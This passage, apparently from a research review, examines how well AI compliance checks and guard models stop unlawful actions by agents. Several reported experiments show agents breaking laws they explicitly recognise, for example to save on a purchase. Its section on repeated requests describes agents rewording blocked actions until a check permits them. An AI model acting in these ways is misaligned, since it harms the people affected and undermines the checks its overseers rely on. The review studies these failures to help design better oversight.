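The six generative models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no correct one. Jev was the most cautious model, choosing a holding in 30% of them, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. In a compliance check, abstaining that often would mean escalating many actions whose legal basis was already among the search results.

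Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Its confidence averaged 91 when it chose a holding even though none was right.

Demir got better results by combining two models. Under his agreement rule, the system accepts an answer only if a generative model and a decision model choose the same option, and sends everything else to a person. On the questions he set aside for this test, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. When pplx-decider also had to agree, wrong citations fell to 9.4%. They did not fall further because the two models often chose the same wrong holding.

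In exchange, needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of questions. To compare the options, Demir uses the score

cost = *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

where *k* is how many needless reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. If *k* is 1, Gemini alone has a cost of 21.4 per 100 questions and the agreement rule 22.1, so the second model isn't worth having. If *k* is 5, the costs are 95.0 and 59.7. The break-even point is

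*k* = (12.7 − 3.0) / (18.4 − 9.4) ≈ 1.1

so the rule is better whenever a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a needless review. At a *k* of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no study that estimates *k* for legal research, and an agency would have to choose its own value for each type of action.

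The score understates how much work people would have to do, because it counts a review only if the correct holding was among the options. If that holding was missing and the models disagreed or abstained, the question counts as correctly answered, but in a compliance check a person would still have to deal with it. About 31% of the questions had no correct holding among the options, so at least a third of all questions would reach a person under the agreement rule. Using Gemini alone, between a fifth and a quarter would. Both shares would be lower if searches failed less often than Demir made them fail.

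Most of the generative models were small, cheap models running at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do. More reasoning may not fully solve the problem, since Demir cites an earlier test in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The missing-authority setup is also artificial. In real research, the closest search result might come from another state or from a case that a higher court has since overruled, and those might be easier or harder for a model to reject than a similar holding from an unrelated case.

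An agent has abstained only if it stops the action. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks, applies this standard by requiring an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. An agent that expresses doubts but takes a critical step anyway does not count as abstaining.

### Rules outside the cited text

A claim can match its source and still be wrong because another rule applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the federal appeal rules sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

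If the answer is "yes" and cites the first provision, a second step that reads only that provision will find that it exists, concerns appeal deadlines and sets a limit of 30 days. An agent handling the case would then treat an appeal on day 45 as too late and abandon it. The unlawful Montana deduction would pass the same kind of check.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging each important claim by whether its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts and jurisdiction, was in force on the relevant date, and has the legal authority the answer attributes to it. They tried this on 18 answers they had written by hand, so it remains untested on real systems. They also recommend that experts confirm a model's judgments about high-risk claims, because models tend to make the same mistakes as the models they judge.

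The Thai test shows how an answer can cite the right section but rely on the wrong version of it, an error that checking the section number would not reveal. A woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not include siblings. The legislature added siblings in 2015. A model given the current text answered that the sister could claim the money, but gave the court's answer when given the old text.

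Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using a ten-point scale based on Thai bar exam grading. When an amendment had changed the rule itself, reading the current text instead of the old one lowered scores by 0.45 points on average. When the relevant law had since been repealed and was missing from the current collection, scores fell by 0.79 points. These average losses are modest, but the score for whether a model cited the same sections as the court did not reflect the effect of the amendments at all.

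An agent mostly needs current law, so it runs the opposite risk of relying on an outdated copy. But a benefits agency recovering an old overpayment may need the rules that applied when it made the payment. The second step therefore needs the date of the events as well as the text and the claim.

The second step has to look beyond the cited text to find a rule that the first answer left out. In Montana, a simple program that opened every cross-reference would find the exception for agency error. When the cited text has no such reference, the second step must run a new search, which can easily miss some statutes, as the eviction-law tests by Zheng and colleagues showed. Repeating the same query on the same collection would probably miss the same statute again, so the new search should at least use different words and target exceptions and prohibitions.

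## Experiments on checks that approve or block an agent's actions

Legal research tools and citation checkers produce answers that somebody still has to turn into a decision. A smaller group of experiments tests systems that decide whether a document or an agent's next action complies with the rules. Only some of these experiments use real law, while the others use company policies, many of which a language model wrote for the test.

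### Agents without a separate check

A company could skip the check and rely on its agent to refuse anything unlawful. The Aithos Foundation tests whether models do refuse with LARA, a set of ten simulated workplaces. Each gives a model business tools, such as email and customer records, and an instruction that would ordinarily be fine but here requires it to break the EU AI Act or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In one, a telecom agent handling a routine plan upgrade is told to collect data on the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. A model counts as complying with the law only if it refuses the unlawful act.

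The foundation's post *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that 18 frontier models complied in 14% to 56% of runs. A panel of AI judges ruled on each transcript, and Aithos then verified the results with a compliance lawyer and corrected the judges' errors. The first LARA results, from May 2026, covered 12 models, with compliance rates of 7% to 54%. Adding models can't raise the bottom of that range, so Aithos must also have dropped, retested or rescored the model that had 7%. The 18-model post doesn't explain the change.

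On average, the models complied in 31% of runs. Aithos then gave them a stricter prompt that named the jurisdiction, told them to follow EU law, quoted the relevant provisions and described the breaches to avoid. The average rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. But as a reader objected under the post, the company in these simulations still tells the agent to break the law. The 44% therefore mostly measures which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. It does not show how often agents break the law when their instructions are lawful, or whether a model with no task of its own would recognize the violation.

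A purchasing experiment suggests that models often recognize the rules they break. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a vendor for toner cartridges. The prompt said that state regulation required an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and had no certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When the prompt stated only the rule, ten of the models always chose a certified vendor. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's to 48%, although five models stayed at 100%.

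Across all versions of the experiment, the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 94% of more than 6,000 violations. They weighed it against the savings. This is an argument for giving the decision to a separate component that isn't responsible for the budget and isn't told the size of the fine.

### Rulings on documents

The closest comparison with legal experts, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), used 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, of the kind a company might submit to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the excerpts, with instructions to make about two-thirds of them fall short of a particular article of the Act. Three members of a six-person team of lawyers, law graduates and law students rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then did the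 same, with the text of the article in the prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts. Its weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.86, and its rating was within one point of the median expert's on all but seven excerpts. The weakest model, o3-mini, had a kappa of 0.62. It rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 2% lower. Overrating is the more dangerous error in a compliance check because it leads to approving actions that should be blocked. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its overrating but also lowered its overall agreement with the experts.

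Marino and colleagues report how closely the model's ratings agree with the experts', but counting missed violations and false blocks requires a cutoff. Suppose a check permits anything rated 4 or higher. If the experts' median is 3 and the model's rating is 4, the two differ by only one point, but the check approves something the experts would have blocked. Such cases could be common, since nearly a fifth of the experts' individual ratings were 3s.

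The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.65. They rated one excerpt about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also rated it 1 would count as badly wrong, even though a cautious agency might want to escalate a case on which its lawyers disagree.

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault built their Canadian agent to score French-language texts against 13 legal instruments, which range from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms to a planning by-law of the City of Trois-Rivières in Quebec. The agent searches this collection once, when the software starts, with the question "what are the key points of this document?" A language model summarizes the three closest of 847 passages, and the same summary accompanies every text the agent scores, whether the text concerns medicine exports or personal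 data. The agent never searches for the law relevant to a particular text before scoring it.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a text passes if it scores above 0.80. If it fails, the model rewrites it up to three times, using its own explanation of what was wrong, and a text that keeps failing goes to a person. Rewriting can fix a real defect in a policy document, but it would be risky for an agent's actions, since it might improve the description without changing the action. The software scores three versions of a text before sending it to a person. If each description of an unlawful action had an independent 5% chance of passing, the action would get through about 14% of the time.

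The evaluation tested only the scoring. A language model wrote 15 statements by invented governments, and the researchers themselves decided which ones were lawful. The agent flagged all ten violations and passed all five lawful statements. With so few texts, the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 72% for catching violations and 57% for passing lawful statements. The violations were also blatant. In one, a government announces a total embargo on medicine exports to another country, including essential medicines for civilians.

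Every unlawful text scored 0.05 or less, and every lawful one scored at least 0.90. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that the model may have recognized the violations without consulting the law, and they did not test this by running the agent without the summary. They conclude that the software works as designed and that its accuracy on realistic texts is unknown.

### Checks on an agent's actions

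The most useful figures come from tests in which a separate model, often called a guard, checks an agent's proposed tool call before it runs. A tool call is the agent's request to run a program, for example to transfer money or open a record. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such guards at Amazon Web Services in *AgentPolicyForge*. The rules came from templates and included a limit on transfer size, a ban on transfers at night and a requirement that two people approve. Each violation used a tool that the policy allowed, so the guard had to examine the details of the call.

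The main test contained 535 episodes with a violation and 535 without. A language model labeled each episode, and the researchers kept an episode only if a person approved its label and a program could reach a definite ruling. In a blind review of 100 episodes, the reviewers agreed with 98% of the labels. The first column of figures below gives the share of violating episodes in which at least one forbidden call ran, which is the closest these studies come to a false permission rate.

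| What stood between the request and the action | Violating episodes let through | Lawful episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna as guard | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B as guard | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
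| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

A separate guard did not always work better than telling the agent the rules. As a guard, GPT-6 Luna let through more violations and blocked more lawful requests than Sonnet 5 did when it was told the rules and checked its own actions. Sonnet 5 is probably the stronger model, and it could revise its plans, whereas the guards could only accept or reject a fixed proposal. The best guard was trained on thousands of similar cases and still missed about one in twelve episodes that contained a violation. The test was also fairly easy, because every violation was visible in a single call and the researchers had discarded cases without a clear answer.

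The guard missed some violating calls because it flagged them without blocking them. It could choose among five responses, from "pass" through "verify" to "block", and only "block" stopped the call. Before training, Qwen3-14B flagged 97% of the individual violating calls as needing at least verification, but many of them ran anyway. If "verify" had held the call for a person, the trained guard would have missed about 3% of violating calls and stopped about 5% of lawful ones. An agency should therefore make sure that its escalations stop the action.

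False blocks add up when an agent takes many steps. Shang and colleagues also ran the trained guard on recordings of agent teams from another benchmark, where it missed 19% of the violating runs and blocked two-thirds of the lawful ones. Only 18 runs were lawful, so the two-thirds figure is rough. A run contained about 15 calls, and one false alarm was enough to block it. If errors were independent, a false alarm on 7% of calls would block two-thirds of lawful runs of that length.

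PolicyGuard-4B, which let through a third of the violating episodes in the table, had done much better on its developers' own benchmark. Wen, Mo and colleagues built this benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, from recordings of web agents (*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, 2025). GPT-4o wrote the rules, such as "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields". Another model supplied most of the labels by imitating human ones. People who relabeled a sample of 287 cases agreed with 89.8% of the existing labels.

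PolicyGuard-4B made 1,091 errors in 12,000 tests, and about 985 were missed violations. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark (42%), the guard missed about 19% of violations and wrongly flagged less than 2% of lawful cases. Its overall accuracy of about 90% does not show this difference. The error rate is no higher than the rate of disagreement over the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

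Wen and colleagues then used the guard as a live filter in a simulation. It blocked 72% of the violating actions the agent proposed. But the agent still had to find a compliant way to finish each task, and the share of tasks it completed without breaking a policy rose only from 10% to 16%.

In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), GPT-4o first extracts rules from policy documents, rewrites them as logical formulas and groups them by the type of action they govern. When an agent is about to act, the system retrieves the rules for that action, gathers evidence on whether each condition holds and runs code to test each rule. It then combines the results into one decision, giving some rules more weight than others. Chen and colleagues tested the system on recordings of web agents in six settings, including an online shop and GitLab, a platform for software projects. They produced the unsafe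 runs by attacking the agent, and people reviewed the labels.

ShieldAgent correctly classified 90% to 92% of runs and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. If each test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, as the design suggests, it missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. The paper's headline recall of 90.1% is the share of broken rules that the system identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught.

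Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each run against the rules one at a time and flag it if it seemed to break any of them. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of the safe runs. Each additional rule gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. With 20 rules and a 1% chance of error on each, the check would wrongly flag about 18% of lawful actions. A legal check that retrieves more statutes to avoid missing one would also raise more false alarms.

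When used live in the same settings, ShieldAgent raised the share of completed tasks that followed the policy from 47% to 65% in the shop and from 23% to 51% on GitLab. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a policy, much worse than the results on recorded runs would suggest.

A checker can also lack the facts it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions that look proper from the conversation but break a policy because of facts recorded elsewhere in the organization. Vermont's food-stamp deduction is this kind of action, because its legality depends on a reimbursement arrangement between two agencies. Without a checker, five models committed the violation in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The study's checker, Sentinel, missed 37 violations and raised five false alarms when compared against human-reviewed labels. The reported accuracy and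 F1 score imply about 600 cases, half of them violations, so Sentinel missed roughly 12% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the other cases.

Some of the facts a check needs appear earlier in the same conversation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns four GDPR requirements, on consent, purpose, data minimization and erasure, into tests of an agent's tool calls. Checks that looked at each call separately caught obvious uses of sensitive data, but missed violations that depended on whether the customer had consented or had already asked the company to erase her data.

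### Translating rules into code

ShieldAgent and several newer systems have a language model translate the policy into code or formal logic in advance. Ordinary software then checks each action against those rules the same way every time. This removes most errors in applying the policy, but an error in the translation affects every decision. A model that rereads Montana's statutes for each claimant may apply the exception for agency error in one case and miss it in the next. If the translation omits the exception, the code permits the deduction for every exempt claimant. However, a lawyer can review the coded rule before anyone uses it, and one correction fixes all later decisions.

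*interwhen* (2026) says a good translation of a policy into code must be sound and complete. It is sound if the code gives the same result as the written rule for every possible input, so omitting the exception to a deduction rule makes it unsound. It is complete if the code enforces every rule in the policy, which fails if a whole prohibition is missing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and do not validate the result.

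Automatic tests can catch some bad translations. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system from their company, Sondera, that translates policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checks that the code is valid, fits the agent's tools and does not contradict itself. A deduction rule that left out its exception would pass these tests. A second language model then compares the code with the original policy, so the result still depends on a model reading the text correctly.

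Mondl and colleagues applied the system to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had drafted the policy with GPT-5.2 and hand-coded 23 of its rules. Depending on the setup, the translated rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, including runs on ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their code covers more of the policy than the handwritten code.

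That may be true, but nobody labeled the runs as compliant or noncompliant with the full policy, so the figures don't separate correct blocks from false ones. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before any change. If the agents in this benchmark never did either, the blocks were correct under the policy but kept the agents from doing their jobs. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can lead developers to turn off the protection entirely.

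*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to guarantee that a check on tool calls follows the formal version of its policy, given the facts the check receives. A proof can't show that the formal version matches the statute.

Missing facts can also change the result. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses policies in Datalog, a logic language that treats anything it can't derive from the supplied facts as false. Suppose the code blocks the Montana deduction if the department caused the overpayment, the claimant reported it and the department did not answer within 30 days. If a clerk never entered the claimant's report, the code treats it as never made and permits the deduction. A safer version of the code permits the deduction only if the file shows that someone has ruled out this exemption, so a missing record blocks the deduction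 or sends the decision to a person.

Conditions that require judgment are hard to translate into code. *Not Self-Decidable* discusses the example of whether a conflict of interest is material. Code can detect that a disclosure mentions a conflict but can't assess how serious the conflict is, so it might approve every disclosure that mentions one. One remedy is to have a language model sort the conditions into those that code can check and those that need judgment. Some models assigned too many conditions to code, and others assigned too many to judgment. The models that missed the fewest violations also cost the most, because they sent more conditions to a judge model.

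These experiments don't show whether translating rules into code reduces false permissions. Testing this would require running the coded rules and a model that reads the original text on the same labeled cases. Shang and colleagues had both the guards and the programs, but note that they did not compare the guards with complete executable checks.

### Rules from the prompt and rules from a search

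In most of these experiments, the model received the applicable rule along with the case. This is true of LARA's stricter prompt, the toner purchases, AIReg-Bench, PolicyGuardBench and the Amazon test. Their error rates measure how well a model applies a rule it has been given, not omissions like those Zheng and colleagues measured on eviction law. The trained guard's 8% was therefore measured with the right rule already supplied, and a check that also had to find the law would presumably miss more.

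Two of the systems search, but their tests provide little evidence of how often they miss relevant rules. The Canadian agent has 847 passages of law and scores every text using a summary of the same three. ShieldAgent retrieves rules by type of action, and its benchmark contains 1,080 rules, but Chen and colleagues designed each attack to break a rule that the system had already extracted. If GPT-4o overlooked a rule in the policy documents, no test case would target it.

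*Agoran* (2025) describes the design closest to a retrieval-grounded compliance check, as part of a marketplace where AI agents negotiate over mobile network resources. An agent can ask whether an offer is legal under current regulations. A search program retrieves the most relevant clauses, and a small language model answers with citations. The system also stores validated answers as precedents for later questions, so a wrong answer that passed validation could lead to more wrong answers. *Agoran* cites legal question-answering benchmarks to support its use of retrieval, but these do not measure how often such a system would approve an unlawful offer.

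No company or agency appears to have published how often a legal check in live use permits actions it should block. The reporters who tested New York's MyCity chatbot came closest, but their test did not produce a rate.

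## What an error rate means when a check decides whether an agent may act

An agency deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know how many unlawful payments its check would let through. Published hallucination rates don't measure this, and even for a single system they depend on what the researchers count. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems on questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil law. One system combined keyword search with GPT-5. In its GDPR answers, an average of 1.5% of the claims lacked support in the evidence or contradicted it. But the answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one such claim. Counting only claims that contradict the evidence lowers this share to 10.7%.

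On the civil law questions, the same change raises the system's rate from 8.3% to 16.6%. That would be impossible if both measures used the same labels, so they apparently compare the claims with different texts.

None of these figures measures the false permission rate, which is the share of unlawful proposed actions that a check permits. Suppose a check handles 100 unlawful deductions and 17 of its answers contain a hallucination, the rate that Magesh and colleagues measured for Lexis+ AI. If those 17 answers get a date wrong but all 100 still block the deduction, no unlawful deduction goes through. If the other 83 accurately quote a duty to deduct but leave out the exemption, at least 83 unlawful deductions go through, even though the hallucination rate is still 17%. When the proposed action is lawful, a hallucination can cause a false block or do no harm.

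### Actions that need authority and actions that a rule may forbid

When an action needs legal authority, as the food-stamp deduction does, the dangerous mistake is finding a provision that does not exist, whereas when an action is lawful unless a rule forbids it, the dangerous mistake is missing that rule.

Counts published by Afane and colleagues imply that Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes to about 60% of the unemployment law questions whose answer was no in the answer key. It gave 596 wrong yes answers, and since about half of its yes answers were right, it also gave about 596 correct ones. Those covered 91% of the questions whose answer was yes, so there were about 655 such questions. The remaining 992 or so of the 1,647 questions had the answer no, and 596 is 60% of 992. The same calculation for Lexis+ AI gives 97 wrong yes answers to about 903 questions whose answer was no, or 11%.

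Both calculations should give the same number of yes answers in the answer key, but the Westlaw AI figures give 655 and the Lexis+ AI figures give 744, partly because the published percentages are rounded. Westlaw AI's rate would be 66% if the key had 744 yes answers, and Lexis+ AI's would be 10% if it had 655.

The table shows what would happen if a check turned these answers directly into decisions.

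| Type of action | Error | Westlaw AI | Lexis+ AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs authority | Unlawful actions permitted | 60% | 11% |
| Needs authority | Lawful actions blocked | 9% | 71% |
| Lawful unless forbidden | Unlawful actions permitted | 9% | 71% |
| Lawful unless forbidden | Lawful actions blocked | 60% | 11% |

Lexis+ AI would be much safer for actions that need authority, and Westlaw AI for actions that a rule may forbid. These rates are averages over 40 types of question, many of which neither authorize nor forbid anything, so they illustrate how the safer tool can depend on the type of action but don't predict how either tool would perform in a real check.

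The Montana deduction depends on both kinds of rule, because the state needs authority to deduct and the claimant must not be exempt. A designer might use Lexis+ AI to look for the authority and Westlaw AI to look for the exemption. If their errors were independent, this combination would let through about 3% or 4% of unlawful deductions. But it would also block about 88% of lawful ones, because the chance of a lawful deduction passing both searches is 0.29 × 0.40, or about 12%.

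If an agent asks which statute authorizes its plan and none does, its question has a false premise. In a set of 142 questions written by legal experts, Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on those with false premises. The tools that Magesh and colleagues audited did fairly well on such questions, so the problem probably varies between systems.

A designer also has to decide what happens when the search finds nothing. For an action that needs authority, the check can safely block or escalate. For an action that is lawful unless forbidden, an empty result may mean that no rule exists or that the search missed one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products on questions about gaps in the document collection. Google's Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, CustomGPT.ai in 9 and OpenAI's retrieval system in 12. The study appears to have links to one of the vendors, so the ranking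 needs independent confirmation. It also found that most wrong answers came with retrieved evidence attached, so escalating every empty search would miss most of the errors.

Permitting an action whenever the search finds nothing also creates a bad incentive, because a company with a worse search would get more permissions. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early forum post on designing agents to obey the law, lists a version of this as an open problem, namely that agents should recognize legal uncertainty without benefiting from ignorance of the law.

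### The two rates

Two rates describe how often a check permits unlawful actions, and they can differ enormously:

false permission rate = unlawful actions permitted / unlawful actions proposed

unlawful share of permits = unlawful actions permitted / all actions permitted

The first describes how well the check catches violations. The second also depends on the base rate, which is how often the agent proposes something unlawful. If *u* is the base rate, *f* the false permission rate and *b* the share of lawful actions that the check blocks, then

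unlawful share of permits = *uf* / (*uf* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*))

In this invented example, a check catches 84% of unlawful actions and blocks 10% of lawful ones. The table shows its results for 10,000 proposed actions at two base rates.

| | 2% unlawful | 20% unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful actions permitted | 32 | 320 |
| Lawful actions permitted | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| Unlawful actions blocked | 168 | 1,680 |
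| Lawful actions blocked | 980 | 800 |
| False permission rate | 16% | 16% |
| Unlawful share of permits | 0.36% | 4.3% |
| Share of blocks that are false | 85% | 32% |

At the lower base rate, 98% of actions would be lawful with no check at all. A vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 99.6% of the actions its check permits are lawful, even though the check permits about one in six unlawful actions (the false permission rate).

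When 2% of proposed actions are unlawful, about six of every seven blocks are mistakes, and the people who review blocked actions may get used to overriding them. The trained guard in the Amazon experiment would have the same problem. Only about 8% of its blocks were false, but half the episodes in that test contained a violation. If 2% of episodes had contained one, about 80% of its blocks would have been false.

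None of the studies of legal tools or guards measured how often agents propose unlawful actions in ordinary work. This base rate probably differs a great deal between agents. An agent that pays approved invoices may almost never propose anything unlawful, while one whose manager has told it to cut costs may do so often. If an agency measured what share of the first agent's permitted actions were unlawful, that figure would be much too low for the second agent.

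### How errors add up over a task

An agent usually takes many actions to finish one task. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of being an unlawful action that the check permits, and the steps are independent, the chance that the task contains at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

In the invented example, 0.32% of all proposed actions are both unlawful and permitted when the base rate is 2%. About 6% of 20-step tasks would then contain at least one unlawful action that the check permitted, rising to 48% of tasks when the base rate is 20%. False blocks accumulate faster, and would interrupt 88% of 20-step tasks in which every step is lawful.

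Steps in the same task are rarely independent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search repeatedly, points out that later searches and reasoning can build on a claim invented in an early step and reinforce it. An agent that wrongly concludes at step 3 that a customer has consented to marketing may rely on that conclusion in every later message.

Such correlation changes how the errors are distributed but not their average number. With a 1% chance of an unlawful action at each step, 1,000 tasks of 20 steps contain about 200 unlawful actions either way. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 182 different tasks. If the steps in each task all fail or all succeed together, they fall in about 10 tasks, with 20 unlawful actions in each. The second pattern is easier to miss when an agency inspects a small sample of tasks, and much worse for the people affected.

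A false permission rate of 16% across tasks could mean that the check has a 16% chance of missing each rule on each occasion, or that it always catches the rules behind 84% of unlawful actions and never catches the rest.

### Why a second check may not help much

Two independent checks that each miss 16% of unlawful actions would both miss only 2.6% of them. But suppose that both search the same index, the searchable version of the legal texts. In 10% of cases the index does not return the rule that forbids the action, so neither check sees it. The other six percentage points of each check's misses come from misreading a rule that it did receive. Even if the misreadings are independent, the chance that both checks miss the same action is

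0.10 + 0.90 × (0.06 / 0.90)² ≈ 10.4%

The second check then removes only about a third of the false permissions, instead of the five-sixths expected if the two checks' errors were independent. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), the choice of embedding model, which determines what the search returns, affected performance more than anything else tested. The result fits the failures in statutory searches, but it needs independent confirmation because the paper recommends one embedding model by name.

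Even if each check ran its own search, both could still make the same errors, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so using better models for both checks would probably make each check more accurate but the pair less independent.

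The same pattern appears in law. Manrique and colleagues also gave their 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or retrieval, not from consensus.

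This conclusion is too strong for a check that can escalate. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. A check that acted only when the models were unanimous would therefore act on at most 100 questions and be wrong on at most 5% of those, compared with 9.5% for the best single model. But it would send the other 205 questions, about two-thirds of the total, to a person. Demir's agreement rule, which used two models, had a similar but smaller effect.

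### Repeated requests for the same action

An agent whose action is blocked may try again, perhaps with a different description of the action. This helps when the block was a mistake, but it also gives an unlawful action more chances to pass. Suppose the check in the invented example judges each attempt independently, 2% of the 10,000 actions are unlawful, and the agent resubmits every blocked action. The table shows when each action first gets permission.

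| Attempt | Lawful actions permitted | Unlawful actions permitted | Unlawful share of permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,820 | 32 | 0.36% |
| Second | 882 | 27 | 3.0% |
| Third | 88 | 23 | 20% |
| Fourth | 9 | 19 | 68% |

By the fourth attempt, the check has permitted half of the 200 unlawful actions. Nearly all the lawful actions have passed by then, so most of the actions still being submitted are unlawful. A permission on the fourth attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, although the check's error rates have not changed.

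In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming by having models write up to 200 solutions to each problem and accepting the first that passed a basic set of tests. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted solutions were wrong. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems early and the remaining ones were harder. When the researchers counted a wrong solution as four times as bad as a correct one was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with computing treated as free.

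Stroebl and colleagues tested only code, but they argue that the limit applies wherever an imperfect test accepts some wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) supports this with a proof that the expected share of false acceptances rises with the number of attempts needed to get the first one. Human experts confirmed the pattern by grading mathematical solutions.

The more a legal check's answers vary on the same facts, the more likely asking again is to change the decision. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes a test of leading models of the time on 500 hard questions drawn from real disputes, each asking which party should win. The models sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again, even with the setting that should make their output as predictable as possible. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports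 instability in a range of newer models when they interpret the ordinary meaning of legal terms.

An agent that rewords its request adds further variation. If it calls a deduction a "benefit adjustment" on the second attempt, the search might return different statutes. Designers can reduce this risk by applying a block to the action itself, so that rewording the request doesn't lift it, and by sending second attempts to a person.

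### Whether a check should only have to match a lawyer

Reasonable people disagree about how low the false permission rate has to be. One view is that a check should be compared with the lawyers and officials who would otherwise decide, since they make many mistakes too. The Labor Department's lawyers missed at least one in six of the provisions in their unemployment survey, whereas STARA missed about one in nine. Lawyers also scored below the AI products in the Vals study. O'Keefe and colleagues report that one speaker at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI noted that even briefs from the largest law firms often contain errors. If a check lets through fewer unlawful deductions than the staff do now, refusing to use it means more people lose money unlawfully.

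An agent can act on a far larger scale than staff can, which adds errors when it takes actions that nobody would otherwise have taken. This is likely if agents are cheap. But if the agency already makes 20,000 decisions a year and its staff have the same error rates as the check, switching to the check for those decisions will not increase the number of errors.

There are better reasons for a stricter standard. A single check can repeat the same misreading thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a hundred officials will misread different statutes and may notice one another's mistakes. Some of an agent's mistaken actions also can't be undone. An agency can't retrieve a medical record after an agent has sent it to the wrong company. It can return money it wrongly withheld, but the claimant may have missed her rent in the meantime. Finally, comparing a lawyer's first draft with an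 agent's completed action leaves out the colleagues, clients and opponents who might catch the lawyer's error.

The fairest comparison is therefore between the agent with its check and the staff, each handling the same actions from start to finish. It should measure how many unlawful actions occur, how they are distributed, and how quickly somebody corrects them. Matching the staff's error rate might be enough for small, reversible payments that a person reviews each week, but it would not be enough for disclosures of private data.

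Workshop participants discussed the related question of how carefully an AI agent must behave to count as reasonable in tort law. Mihailis Diamantis objects that comparing AI with reasonable people may set too low a standard, since AI "can and should outperform humans on many tasks". He proposes calling an AI unreasonable if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn compares AI to professionals, whom the law holds to a higher standard than laypeople. She also proposes assessing both the AI and its developer, and lowering the developer's standard of care the more reasonably the AI behaved.

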